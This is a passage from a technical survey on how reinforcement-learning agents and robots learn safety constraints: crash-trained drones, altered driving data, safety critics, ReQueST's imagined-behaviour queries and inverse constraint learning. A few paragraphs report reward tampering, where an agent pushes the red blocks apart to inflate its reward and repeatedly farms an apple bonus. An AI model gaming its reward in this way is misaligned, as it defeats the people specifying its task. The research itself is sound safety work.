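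The method needs few violations, but their number limits the miss rate it can guarantee. With N violations, a new unsafe state's distance is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 distances. It is therefore the farthest with probability 1/(N + 1), and no useful threshold can guarantee a lower miss rate. The limit is about 4% with 25 violations and 0.8% with the 120 from Pong. Guaranteeing at most one missed unsafe state in 1,000 takes 999 violations. A person could collect them in 37 hours at the beginner's rate in Pong, but would need two and a half years of uninterrupted watching with the experienced agent.

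The guarantee also depends on the robot's policy staying the same. By design, the classifier extrapolates optimistically, treating every state far from the recorded violations as safe. The calibration ensures only that the current policy rarely reaches unsafe states among these. An agent that keeps learning, as in Road Runner, can change its policy until it reaches them often. When Feldman and colleagues used the classifier to make a quadcopter fly more safely, they added a backup mode that steers back towards states recorded in safe flights whenever the planned path comes too close to a known violation.

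## Producing violations on purpose with drones, cars and simulators

A person watching a beginner play Pong needs about 37 hours to collect 999 violations. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) built a drone that collected violations more than ten times as fast, because its only task was to hit things. It crashed 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments over about 40 hours of flight, or roughly once every 13 seconds.

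### A drone that crashes for a living

The drone was a cheap hobby model with a protective hull. After take-off it picked a random direction and flew straight until it hit something. Its accelerometer registered the impact, a program that tracks position from camera images guided it back to its starting point, and it set off in a new direction. Nobody had to label the images by hand, because those from the start of each flight counted as safe and those from just before the impact as unsafe. The researchers discarded the ones in between.

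They chose random directions because a human pilot would have favoured certain obstacles. After training a first classifier on these flights, they used it to steer the drone and collected more crashes, which happened only where the classifier was wrong. The Road Runner agent found the gap in its classifier in the same way, but in the drone flights the search for such gaps was part of the data collection.

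The classifier predicts only whether the drone can safely fly straight ahead. To steer, the drone applies it to the whole camera image and to the left and right parts separately. If the way ahead looks safe, the drone flies on and veers towards the side with the better score. Otherwise it stops and turns to that side until the score for flying straight is high enough.

Gandhi and colleagues compared it with three alternatives at six sites, two of which the drone had seen in training. The first was a straight flight in the best possible direction. The second used a network that estimates depth from a single image, and networks of this type are usually trained on about 220,000 indoor examples. The third was a human pilot who saw only the drone's camera image. The table gives the average distance flown before a collision, in metres, over five flights.

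| Site | Straight line | Depth network | Crash-trained classifier | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass door | 3.3 | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor (seen in training) | 6.2 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Building entrance (seen in training) | 2.7 | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Narrow hallway | 6.2 | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Hallway with chairs | 2.7 | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
| Hall with right-angle turns | 4.2 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |

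The depth network did worst at the glass door because it predicts open space where there is glass. The crash data included collisions with glass, although nobody had planned for them. Still, a drone that hits a wall every 22 metres is safe only if the collisions do little harm.

The results also depend on how many steps before the impact count as unsafe. *Collision Replay* (2021) rebuilt the classifier with cut-offs from two to eight steps. The eight-step cut-off halved the error of the distance estimates derived from the classifier's output, but the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.85 to 0.62.

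### Bending recorded drives into collisions

Crashing a car 11,500 times would be too expensive. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), from the self-driving car company Waymo, used about 60 days of continuous expert driving with no collisions. A network trained only to imitate that driving sometimes hit a car parked on a narrow street, or got stuck behind it.

Their network receives a map drawn from above, with every road user as a box, so they could alter a recording just by moving a box. They kept the start and end of a recorded stretch, moved the car's position at the midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, and turned the car there by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path through the three points. They discarded paths too sharply curved to drive but kept those that ran into other cars or off the road.

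These collisions need no human label because they follow from the geometry. Let B(x, y) be the predicted probability that the car will cover a pixel of the map, and let O(x, y) be 1 where there is another road user and 0 elsewhere. The collision loss is the average of B × O over all pixels, and a similar loss measures overlap with the area off the road. This hand-written cost function would have had little effect without the altered paths, because once a network has learned to copy drivers who never collide, its predicted boxes hardly overlap with anything and the loss provides almost no training signal.

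The altered paths also contain bad driving, which the network should not imitate. Bansal and colleagues therefore gave them a tenth of the weight of real examples. In the final version they also switched off the imitation losses for a random half of the training examples, which they call imitation dropout. They tested five versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation:

- **Recovering from a bad position before a bend.** Pure imitation never recovered. Adding altered paths solved half the cases, and adding the collision and road losses solved no more. Both versions that also reduced the influence of imitation solved all of them.
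- **Passing a parked car.** The version with imitation dropout collided in 10% of cases. All the others collided in about half, including one that simply halved the weight of imitation.
- **Following a slow car.** Here halving the weight worked better. In the two hardest variations, the version with imitation dropout tried to get around the slow car and grazed the edge of the road.

The parked-car test shows that staged violations may achieve little if the rest of the training counteracts them. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) avoids this conflict by using collisions only to lower the estimated value of actions, so the policy never imitates them.

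Bansal and colleagues' final version also drove far better than pure imitation, though it predicted the experts' paths less accurately. A team that compared the two only on recorded drives would have chosen the one that drove worse.

Altering raw camera images in this way was too difficult in 2018. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) do it with editable 3D reconstructions of recorded streets. Their program puts a car from the scene on a collision course with the recording car, computes an escape by swerving or braking, and renders what the cameras would have seen. They obtained 188 usable scenarios from 53 scenes and trained two driving systems on 100 of those scenarios.

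On a separate benchmark of simulated near-collisions, the collision rate of one system, SparseDrive, fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. The other system, UniAD, improved only modestly, although its planned paths came much closer to the correct ones. Some of SparseDrive's gain may come from the nine evasive manoeuvres that the researchers added to the 18 standard ones it chooses from, rather than from the training data.

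### Safety critics trained on staged violations

The drone's classifier warns a fixed number of steps before an impact. A safety critic can learn from the data how danger builds up over time. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained one on violations collected before the agent began to learn its task. It satisfies

Q(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 − c_t) γ E[Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})],

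where c_t is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Q is therefore 1 at a violation, γ one step before a certain violation and γ² two steps before. If Q exceeds a threshold for the action that the agent proposes, a second policy takes over, which has learned to choose actions with a low Q. On their real robot, γ was 0.55 and the threshold 0.05. Since 0.55⁵ is just above 0.05, even a certain violation sets off the alarm at most five steps ahead.

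To stage violations in navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In a task where a gripper must pull out one block without toppling the others, they added random noise to the gripper's movements near the blocks. Violations made up 1.8% to 17% of the resulting datasets, compared with 0.2% in the warehouse.

In simulation, the method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method, and about three times as many on a surgical robot arm. Performance dropped sharply without the staged data. In the block task, the method worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of the usual 20,000. If the share of violations stayed the same, those steps contained only about 18 violations. The warehouse has more, but the block task has one simple kind of violation, and the critic kept learning as the agent acted.

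Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the second policy was already in control when a violation occurred. In the mazes and the basic block task it usually was, so the critic had detected the danger but the rescue failed or came too late. On the real robot, which worked from camera images, the second policy was never in control when a violation occurred, because the critic had failed to detect the danger each time.

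This kind of pretraining can vary widely in quality. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), an agent made no mistakes in three runs when guarded by one pretrained safety policy, but more than 25 when guarded by another. In a pole-balancing task, the ensemble of critics disagreed strongly before a typical failure, which suggests that the safety policy had received little training in those states.

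In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had people steer a real robot arm by remote control into failures it was likely to meet later. Recording these failures, along with demonstrations of success and recovery, took 30 to 60 minutes per task. A dynamics model trained on the recordings predicts failures over the next few steps, and a recovery policy takes over when the predicted risk is too high. Compared with the same learner without these safeguards, failures during learning fell by 73.1% on three real tasks and by 43.6% in simulation.

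Replacing this look-ahead with Recovery RL's simpler critic increased failures in all four simulated tasks. In a ball-kicking task, the number of episodes with a failure rose from 879 to 1,687. Even 879 failures in a million steps is far from zero. The dynamics model and the recovery policy both stay fixed while the agent learns, so any gap in them remains, as in Road Runner.

### Using the planner to find the critic's mistakes

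In a simulator, training can continue until the critic no longer misses the violations that the planner finds. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) applies this to Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and explores the most promising branches furthest. A safety critic cuts off branches whose expected cost exceeds the limit. The method needs a fast, rough simulator for planning and a slower, accurate one for training.

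During training, the planner acts in the accurate simulator and subtracts the usual penalty, λ × cost, from the reward. The program keeps adjusting λ, which produces both reckless and cautious episodes. An ensemble of critics learns from all of them and then prunes the planner's search in the next round.

The planner avoids a branch if the critic overestimates its cost, and may lose some reward as a result. If the critic underestimates the cost, the planner can take the branch, and the simulator reveals the true cost. That episode becomes training data, so the next critic should not make the same mistake. The cycle repeats until the planner stays within the limit.

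In the warehouse, the planner would take the shortcut across the dock and fall off in simulation, which would supply the missing example. The planner's tendency to choose plans with underestimated costs causes accidents after deployment, but in simulation it helps to find the errors. The argument covers only situations that the planner visits in the simulator. It also assumes that retraining removes one underestimate without creating another, and that the simulator includes the drop.

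Parthasarathy and colleagues tested the last condition on a small grid where wind pushes the agent downwards on 30% of its moves through certain squares. The planning simulator had no wind, while the training simulator applied it on 25% of moves. The trained critic steered the agent away from the windy route, and the agent committed no violations in 100 episodes. An earlier planner without such a critic used both routes and broke the constraint. In another task, a rover incurs a cost each time it uses a sensor to inspect rocks. The rover was less safe when the training simulator exaggerated the sensor's accuracy by up to 32.5% than when the error was at most 11.7%.

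The method also handles uncertainty optimistically. If the critics in the ensemble disagree too much, the planner ignores their prediction and leaves the branch open. With a disagreement threshold of 0.1, the planner ignored most predictions and exceeded the cost limit, but with a threshold of 0.5, it acted on more of the warnings and stayed within the limit.

### Learning from failures without certified safe examples

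Staged failures provide unsafe examples, but safe examples are harder to identify because a step may have been dangerous even if nothing went wrong afterward. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, avoid this problem by training a classifier to distinguish steps that led to a violation from steps drawn at random from all the agent's experience, including dangerous ones.

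Suppose a certain action in a certain state appears 100 times among the random steps, and 20 of those cases led to a violation. The classifier then sees it 20 times as a failure and 100 times as a random step, so its ideal output is F = 20/120 = 1/6. The risk follows from

P(violation | state, action) = F/(1 − F),

which gives (1/6)/(5/6) = 0.2, the correct share. Because the risk cannot exceed 1, they limit F to at most 0.5.

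The agent's reward falls in proportion to the predicted risk, and an episode ends early if that risk passes 0.9. In tests with four simulated robots that must not fall over, the method performed about as well as a leading method that uses a learned dynamics model. It did better on two robots and slightly worse on the other two, where it needed more failures at the start. Ending episodes early prevents accidents, but it also keeps the agent from finding out whether the predicted risk was a false alarm.

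The method removes the need for safe labels but does not improve coverage. If training draws failures in proportion to their frequency, a classifier with no information about a state again predicts the base rate. If training draws failures and random steps in equal numbers, the classifier instead outputs F = 0.5, which means a risk of 1. Unfamiliar states would then be treated as certainly dangerous, but so would every familiar step that is more common before failures than in general.

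### The failures nobody staged

Crashing on purpose is practical only where the damage is affordable. Gandhi and colleagues could replace the drone's hull cheaply, and the warehouse operators could perhaps pad a robot and drive it into shelves, but a fall from the loading dock might destroy it. Even when failures are harmless, engineers often discard the recordings. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, most datasets still consist largely of successful demonstrations, and failure data remain limited in scale.

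Several recent projects therefore create failures from recordings, and a learned model can also generate violations for people or a written rule to label. *Guardian* (2025) derives failures automatically from successful robot demonstrations, simulated and real. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) changes a robot's recorded actions and uses a world model to generate video of the result. The four kinds of change make the gripper close late, close weakly or open when it should not, or make the arm move to the wrong place. A detector trained on these videos has no examples of other kinds of failure.

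In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) at NVIDIA use recordings of real failures to generate new videos. They take the motion from a failure, such as dropping a reel of electronic components, and insert it into the recording of a successful attempt. A world model then generates the video that would follow. The inserted motion sometimes succeeds in its new setting, so language models label what each video shows and people check the labels. They made 108 videos from 27 recorded failures and used 75 of the videos.

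A detector trained on these videos and 66 real episodes caught 33 of 36 failures in a separate recording session, while the best detector trained on real data alone caught 28. Of the 41 failure-free episodes, the number with a false alarm fell from five to none. In a second set of tasks, the share of failures that a small model caught rose from 82.5% to 96.7% for putting a can in a drawer, but stayed at 53.3% for placing test tubes in a rack.

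All the failures in the first task were missed pickups, slips during pickup or drops during handover. The test session also contained a drop during transport, which Santhosh and colleagues excluded because it fitted none of these categories. The score of 33 out of 36 therefore does not measure how the detector handles a new kind of failure.

Traffic generators have the same limit. Theocharous and colleagues stage crossing and head-on encounters but leave out rear-end collisions because they wanted situations where the car must take evasive action. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) balances its dataset over five collision types, which people also had to choose.

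Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, argue that hand-designed rules for making one car threaten another limit the variety of collisions. Their program starts from the moment of impact. It uses a model trained on real traffic to predict where another vehicle could plausibly be and how fast it would be moving, places that vehicle in contact with the target car, and reconstructs its path backwards in time. Driving agents trained on these scenarios had 31% fewer collisions in safety-critical scenes based on real traffic. The method depends less on human imagination, but a model of ordinary traffic will tend to produce collisions that begin with ordinary driving and is less likely to generate, for example, a car going the wrong way down a motorway.

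One defense of deliberate failure is that engineers need not list every danger. The drone hit glass windows by flying in random directions, and a planner in an accurate simulator can find dangers that its designers never considered. What the drone learned can also carry over to new places, since four of its six test sites were new to it. But they were all indoor spaces with walls and furniture to hit, so they are better evidence about new places than about new kinds of danger. Li and colleagues leave generalizing to unseen kinds of failure for future work, and suggest training failure models on many tasks and robots at once. In the warehouse, random driving would eventually find the edge of the dock, but only if the operators let the robot go there.

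## Asking people to judge imagined behaviour

If a program showed the warehouse operators a picture of a robot about to cross the edge of the dock, they could label the picture unsafe without any robot going there. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method built around such pictures. A program invents behaviour that an agent might show, a person judges it, and a reward model learns from the answers. The person doesn't have to wait for real violations, as the overseer in the Atari games did for most of their hours, or pick examples from existing recordings.

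### How ReQueST composes its questions

The method, called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), starts from recordings of an agent moving through its environment, usually at random. A generative model learns from these recordings to produce new trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and to estimate how likely any given trajectory is. The likelihood of a trajectory τ is

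p(τ) ∝ p(s_0) × p(s_1 | s_0, a_0) × p(s_2 | s_1, a_1) × …,

the probability of the starting state times the dynamics model's probability for each later state. If the states are camera images, an encoder compresses each one into a few dozen numbers, and a decoder turns imagined states back into pictures that a person can look at.

The reward model predicts whether a person would label each step good, unsafe or neutral. It averages the outputs of four classifiers, multiplies the probability of each label by a fixed reward, and adds the results. In one task the rewards were 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral, so a step with a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe scored 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The predicted probability of "unsafe" serves as the cost model.

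To compose a question, the program searches for the trajectory that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

J is the query objective, which scores how useful it would be to label this trajectory, and λ sets the weight given to realism. Each round produces one trajectory for each of four query objectives, and the person labels every step. The program then retrains the four classifiers on all the labels so far and produces new trajectories to label. This continues until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.

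| Query objective | What the person sees |
|---|---|
| High uncertainty | Behaviour on which the four classifiers disagree most |
| High predicted reward | Behaviour that the reward model rates best |
| Low predicted reward | Behaviour that the reward model rates worst |
| Novelty | Behaviour least like anything labelled so far |

The objective that selects imagined behaviour with high predicted reward is the one meant to find missed dangers. After training, the agent plans by maximizing the same predicted reward, so a person is likely to be asked about a dangerous plan before the agent would choose it. In the warehouse, the program would propose the shortcut across the dock because its predicted reward is 12, compared with 10 for the known route, and an operator would label it unsafe. C-MCTS also used a planner to find a critic's mistakes, but it needed a simulator that contained the true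 cost, whereas here the person supplies it.

Asking people about imagined behaviour with low predicted reward mainly balances the classes in the training data. These questions add examples of what the reward model already considers unsafe, so they are less likely to reveal an unsuspected danger. In a car-racing game, leaving them out hurt performance more than leaving out any other kind of question, because unsafe states were rare unless the program searched for them.

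The uncertainty objective would not lead to questions about the dock if all four classifiers agreed that it was safe, as ensembles trained only on safe labels can. The novelty objective still could, because it does not depend on the predictions, but it needs a good measure of difference. In a test with handwritten digits, the novelty questions helped at first but later became a hindrance because the objective kept producing digits that looked alike.

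### A trap that ordinary exploration misses

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a small navigation task in which an agent in a unit square must reach a goal region without entering a trap. The agent starts in the corner near the goal during training and in the opposite corner, close to the trap, during the test. Two baseline methods could collect judgements only on states that an agent had visited during training. One used an agent that maximized the current model's predicted reward, and the other used an agent that moved at random.

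Neither baseline reached the trap, so their reward models detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time in the test. Reddy and colleagues' reward model detected all of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. The agent had visited no states while the reward model was learning, because people were asked to judge only imagined behaviour.

The questions also exposed and corrected an optimistic extrapolation. The method began with a few labelled demonstrations, in which the agent moved up and to the right through neutral states until it reached the goal. The reward model extended this trend and predicted even higher reward beyond the goal. The first high-reward questions therefore came from the far corner, and the user labelled them neutral. Later high-reward questions were concentrated inside the goal, low-reward questions inside the trap, and uncertainty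 questions along the borders of both.

The result is less general than it looks. Reddy and colleagues deliberately built the task so that ordinary exploration would miss the trap. When they tested the agents from the same starting point as in training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines. The user was a program that always gave the right label. The researchers also wrote the dynamics model for this task by hand, so the experiment did not test whether a learned model could depict a trap missing from its recordings.

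### Realistic questions and informative ones

The weight λ controls how much the behaviour in a question can differ from the recordings. Suppose the log-likelihood is −5 for the warehouse robot's known route and −25 for the shortcut. With the predicted rewards of 10 and 12, the known route scores 10 − 5λ and the shortcut 12 − 25λ. The program asks about the shortcut only if λ is below 0.1. Above that, the operator sees the known route again and the reward model learns little. But if λ is too low, the program may produce pictures that nobody can interpret, or situations that the agent will never meet.

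In the navigation task, λ = 0 was essential. Each question was a single step from the starting corner, and the agent can move at most 0.01 in one step, so questions that obeyed the dynamics could cover only places within 0.01 of the start. With λ = 0, the program could place the agent anywhere, including inside the trap. Such questions were still easy to answer because the state was only a pair of coordinates, and no pair looks unrealistic. Reddy and colleagues tried only the two extremes in this task, and they had designed it so that λ = 0 should work and the other extreme should fail.

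In the car-racing game, λ = ∞ worked best. This setting requires every imagined state to follow from the previous one according to the dynamics model. States were images of the track from above, and unrealistic images can be hard for a person to label. The training and test tracks also came from the same distribution. With λ = 0, the imagined behaviour in the novelty questions moved toward the blank white area beyond the edge of the map. For the handwritten digits, an intermediate value of λ worked best.

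How much the warehouse operators could learn from this depends on how their cost model represents a state. If its inputs are map coordinates, a question with λ = 0 can ask about a point just past the edge of the dock, and a single "unsafe" label supplies information that no class weight could. If its inputs are camera images, the decoder has learned to draw aisles and shelves and probably can't draw a dock. The digit experiment avoided this problem because its generative model had learned from images of all ten digits, even though the training environment contained only 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4. The method therefore still needs recordings that cover the new states, but these are used to train the generative model and don't need labels.

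### Ten hours of judging, 160 hours of exploring

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used real people instead of the simulated users and a first-person 3D world instead of the small tasks. The agent had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. It could fall off the edge of the platform in one version of the world, and had to avoid two red blocks in the other.

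Twenty contractors first spent eight hours each exploring the world. They were told to see and do as much as possible without falling off or touching the blocks, and their 15,000 recordings trained the dynamics model. Giving feedback took much less time. A contractor watched imagined clips of 50 frames and used the mouse to draw a curve between −1 and 1 showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 clips followed random actions and took eight hours to judge. The program found the other 200 by searching for the highest or lowest predicted reward, and these took two hours to judge. Rahtz and colleagues did not use the uncertainty and novelty objectives.

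They compared the agent with a standard one that learned by acting and received the true rewards, including a penalty for each fall. Even in the best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. Training with ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on platform size, and all of them were mistakes by contractors during the 160 hours of exploration. The ReQueST agent collected two apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three.

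The blocks were a test of tampering, in which an agent interferes with the mechanism that rewards it. The distance between the two blocks determined the standard agent's reward. The agent learned to push them as far apart as it could, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and it hardly learned to collect apples. A person watching a clip can object to this behaviour even though the reward is high. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task in this version, although it touched the blocks fairly often in the smallest arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

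### A cost learned without a recorded violation

The contractors sometimes fell, so the dynamics model's training data included falls, and the agent's safe behaviour might have depended on them. Rahtz and colleagues therefore removed every recording that contained an unsafe state. They retrained the dynamics model on the rest, collected new judgements on the clips it produced and trained new reward models. The resulting agents were about as safe as before.

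This control run uses a dataset without any violations, the hardest case in the warehouse arithmetic. People's judgements supplied the missing negative examples. The contractors were told to draw the lowest value as soon as the agent came close to the edge, so a clip did not need to show a fall. Cautious explorers often come close to an edge, and their recordings gave the dynamics model enough data to generate the approach. States near a hazard made up 30% of each training batch, far more than their share of the clips.

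The run does not show that a dynamics model can simulate a danger when its training data contains nothing close to it. The contractors had toured the whole platform, including its edges, but the warehouse recordings never show the dock. The operators could drive a robot slowly towards the edge of the dock, stop a metre short, and label the last few images unsafe. This would take an afternoon and lose no robots, but they would have to know about the danger beforehand.

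### What the person has to see

Rahtz and colleagues point out that some tasks have no near-unsafe states. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor is safe until it opens its grip, and then the cup can't be saved. They suggest that a dynamics model might learn from dropped plastic cups, or that an agent might stay close enough to rewarded behaviour never to open its grip. Staying close to rewarded behaviour fails when the danger lies on the way to the goal, as the red blocks did.

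The person must also recognize the danger. That is easy with a cliff, but the researchers expect that future AI systems may find forms of tampering that people cannot detect. Choosing different questions would not help then, because the person would label the dangerous behaviour good.

The picture must also be clear enough to judge. Apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. If the first frame did not show the red blocks, the dynamics model put them in arbitrary places. The model can also show an escape that isn't possible, and a person who trusts the clip will then label a dangerous situation safe.

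Contractors were instructed to draw a 0 when a clip became too blurry to interpret, the same value they gave to a view of a bare wall. The reward model was therefore trained on the same label for unclear views as for views with nothing dangerous in them. Clips are likely to be blurriest where recordings are sparse, so this rule could teach the optimism that the method should remove. Drawing −1 would be pessimistic, but it would also steer the agent away from every place that looks blurry in the clips. Leaving blurry frames out of training would avoid both false labels, but the reward model would then have to extrapolate to those frames.

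The researchers had added a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, which the agent earned when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped. The agent sometimes collected this bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. The high-reward questions could not reveal this behaviour, because the search for them used the learned reward without the bonus. The researchers also chose the settings of their reward models by watching how the finished agents did in the actual environment, since the imagined one was not accurate enough. They acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real-world application.

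### Letting the person drive

Composing questions takes a lot of computing. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, ran ReQueST with a real user on the car-racing game, and each 50-step question took more than three minutes to compute. The best model needed 75 questions, which meant about four hours of waiting. In their own method, DROPJ, the user plays the game inside the world model and deliberately drives onto the grass as well as along the road. Ten episodes took five minutes, and the trajectories were more varied than ReQueST's.

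The program then shows the user pairs of short clips from these drives. The user says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which one is better. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the reward model predicts that the user will prefer the first with probability

e^R₁/(e^R₁ + e^R₂).

When only the first clip is safe, the training target for this probability is 1. When both are safe and the user prefers the first, the target is 0.75, which the model meets when R₁ − R₂ = ln 3, or about 1.1. No finite difference meets a target of 1, so training keeps widening the difference between safe and unsafe clips even after the model has learned the order of the safe ones. After 500 such questions, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than after the same number of plain preference questions, although it also drove more cautiously.

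A second person answered the same questions, which gives some idea of how reliable such judgements are. When at least one clip was unsafe and both people answered, they disagreed on 6 of 293 questions (2%). When both clips were safe, they disagreed on 23%. So people may agree more readily on what is dangerous than on what is good driving. The reward model relies on this agreement. When Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately corrupted answers about unsafe clips, the car stayed fairly safe with up to 10% of them wrong and failed once the share passed 15%.

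Both people also skipped 172 of the 600 questions, partly because the world model had drawn things that made no sense. Skipping avoids the false "neutral" label, but it leaves the reward model without labels for the situations the world model draws worst. The reward model also still relied on appearance. The car coped when the researchers changed the colour of only the road or only the grass, but did much worse when they changed both.

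Unlike the control run in 3D, DROPJ needs recordings of failures, because the user can't practise driving onto the grass unless the world model has learned what happens there. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including past failures or harmless imitations of them, and their own recordings contained deliberate mistakes. Another drawback is that the user drives before any reward model exists, so the drives cover the dangers the user thinks of rather than the mistakes the reward model has actually made, which ReQueST's high-reward questions target. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest adding a few rounds of ReQueST after the drives.

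### Editing a hazard into the picture

Large video models can show people dangers that no robot has recorded. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) took a model trained on a large collection of general videos and trained it further on robot recordings. An image editor adds a new object to a photograph of the robot's workspace, and the video model then predicts what the cameras would see as the robot's policy acts.

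The researchers used the system to look for unsafe behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot reached for it and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. The real robot did the same when the researchers recreated the scenes with real props. For the warehouse, an editor could perhaps draw a dock that the robot had never approached, and the video model might have learned from other videos that things fall off edges.

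People scored the videos in the main experiments, and their scores accurately ranked eight versions of the robot's policy, but the tasks were ordinary ones, such as putting fruit in a box. Recreating scenes in which the simulator predicted harm can reveal false alarms, but not harms it failed to predict. The clips lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, Yu (2026) also warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe. Choromanski and colleagues used the videos to evaluate policies and did not train a cost model on the scores, although this is possible in principle.

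### Replacing the person with a model

They also plan to score the videos with vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Other researchers already use such models to judge imagined outcomes while a robot is working. In *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025), a world model predicts the results of several possible plans and a vision-language model helps choose among them. The world model's training data include both failed and successful attempts, so that it can predict the results of bad plans too.

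In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found that these judges are often overconfident. In their system, a vision-language model describes each imagined outcome in words, then picks the description that best fits the user's instruction or answers "none of the above". They calibrate the model's confidence with conformal prediction, the technique used in the quadcopter experiments to set a threshold with a guaranteed miss rate. If several answers remain plausible after calibration, the robot asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over.

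This focuses human attention on cases where the judge is unsure, but as with the quadcopter, the guarantee doesn't cover situations unlike the calibration data. The judge also chooses the outcome that matches the instruction, and that outcome could still be dangerous. Because the judge works from short descriptions, a hazard that a description leaves out can't affect its choice.

In Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025), *VLM-SAFE*, a vision-language model judges danger only in recorded driving. It gives each frame a safety score between 0 and 1, based on the camera image and the car's speed. A world model then learns to predict these scores for the states it imagines, which avoids calling the large model during training. The vision-language model may well be able to recognise that children near a stopped school bus call for caution. But if the recordings contain no such scene, it never scores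 one, and the predicted score is an extrapolation like any other cost model's. ReQueST avoids this by having people judge the imagined states directly.

*SafeDojo (2026)* also uses no human judge. It trains a robot arm's policy inside a video model, where a small network predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle at each imagined step. In simulated tasks with obstacles close to the target, the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. With obstacles further away, a layout not used in training, it roughly matched the best method that learned without a world model. The collision predictor itself had to be trained on violations, using 750 simulated trajectories with a collision and 750 without one for each group of four tasks.

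## Inferring what is forbidden from safe demonstrations

The warehouse drivers never crossed the loading dock, although that shortcut would have earned a reward of 12 instead of 10. If they knew about it and wanted the higher reward, something must have kept them from taking it. A cost model trained only on the recorded states can't use this evidence, because those states don't include the dock.

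Inverse constraint learning, also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, infers an unknown constraint from such choices. Given safe demonstrations and the reward that the demonstrators were pursuing, it looks for a constraint that would explain why they passed up behaviour with a higher reward. If a planner would go onto the dock for a higher reward but the demonstrators did not, that is evidence that the dock is dangerous. The method requires no robot crashes or hand-labelled images. It addresses missing coverage rather than class imbalance, since it supplies unsafe examples from places that the recordings never show.

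### Cheaper routes that nobody took

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They assume the demonstrator minimizes a known task cost, such as path length, which is separate from the safety cost. The algorithm also takes as input how the robot moves, the limits of its controls, and the start and goal of each task. Any trajectory that respects all of these and reaches the goal at a lower task cost than the demonstration must break the unknown constraint somewhere, because otherwise an optimal demonstrator would have taken it.

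They collect such trajectories by hit-and-run sampling. A trajectory is a list of states and controls, so it can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space, and the lower-cost trajectories fill a region of that space. The program starts at one point in the region, picks a random direction, jumps a random distance that keeps it inside the region, and repeats. In the long run, the samples cover the region evenly.

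Each sampled trajectory is unsafe as a whole, but the program doesn't know which of its states is to blame. It therefore divides the space into cells and gives each cell z a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. An integer program, a problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers, then looks for values that satisfy two conditions:

Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of each demonstration,

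Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of each cheaper trajectory.

The second condition gives little information about which cells are unsafe when a trajectory is long. If a trajectory crosses ten cells that no demonstration has visited, those cells can be safe or unsafe in 1,024 combinations, and the condition rules out only the one in which all ten are safe. If it crosses only one unvisited cell, that cell must be unsafe. Chou and colleagues therefore also vary short pieces of a demonstration while holding the rest fixed, so that each new trajectory crosses few unvisited cells.

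A small grid example shows how much the lower-cost trajectories add. The robot moves between 25 cells, including diagonally, and takes the shortest path that avoids a U-shaped unsafe area. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets, or about 34 million. The program can list every lower-cost path here, so it doesn't need to sample them.

| Demonstrations | Unsafe sets that fit the safe paths | Unsafe sets left after adding the cheaper paths |
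|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

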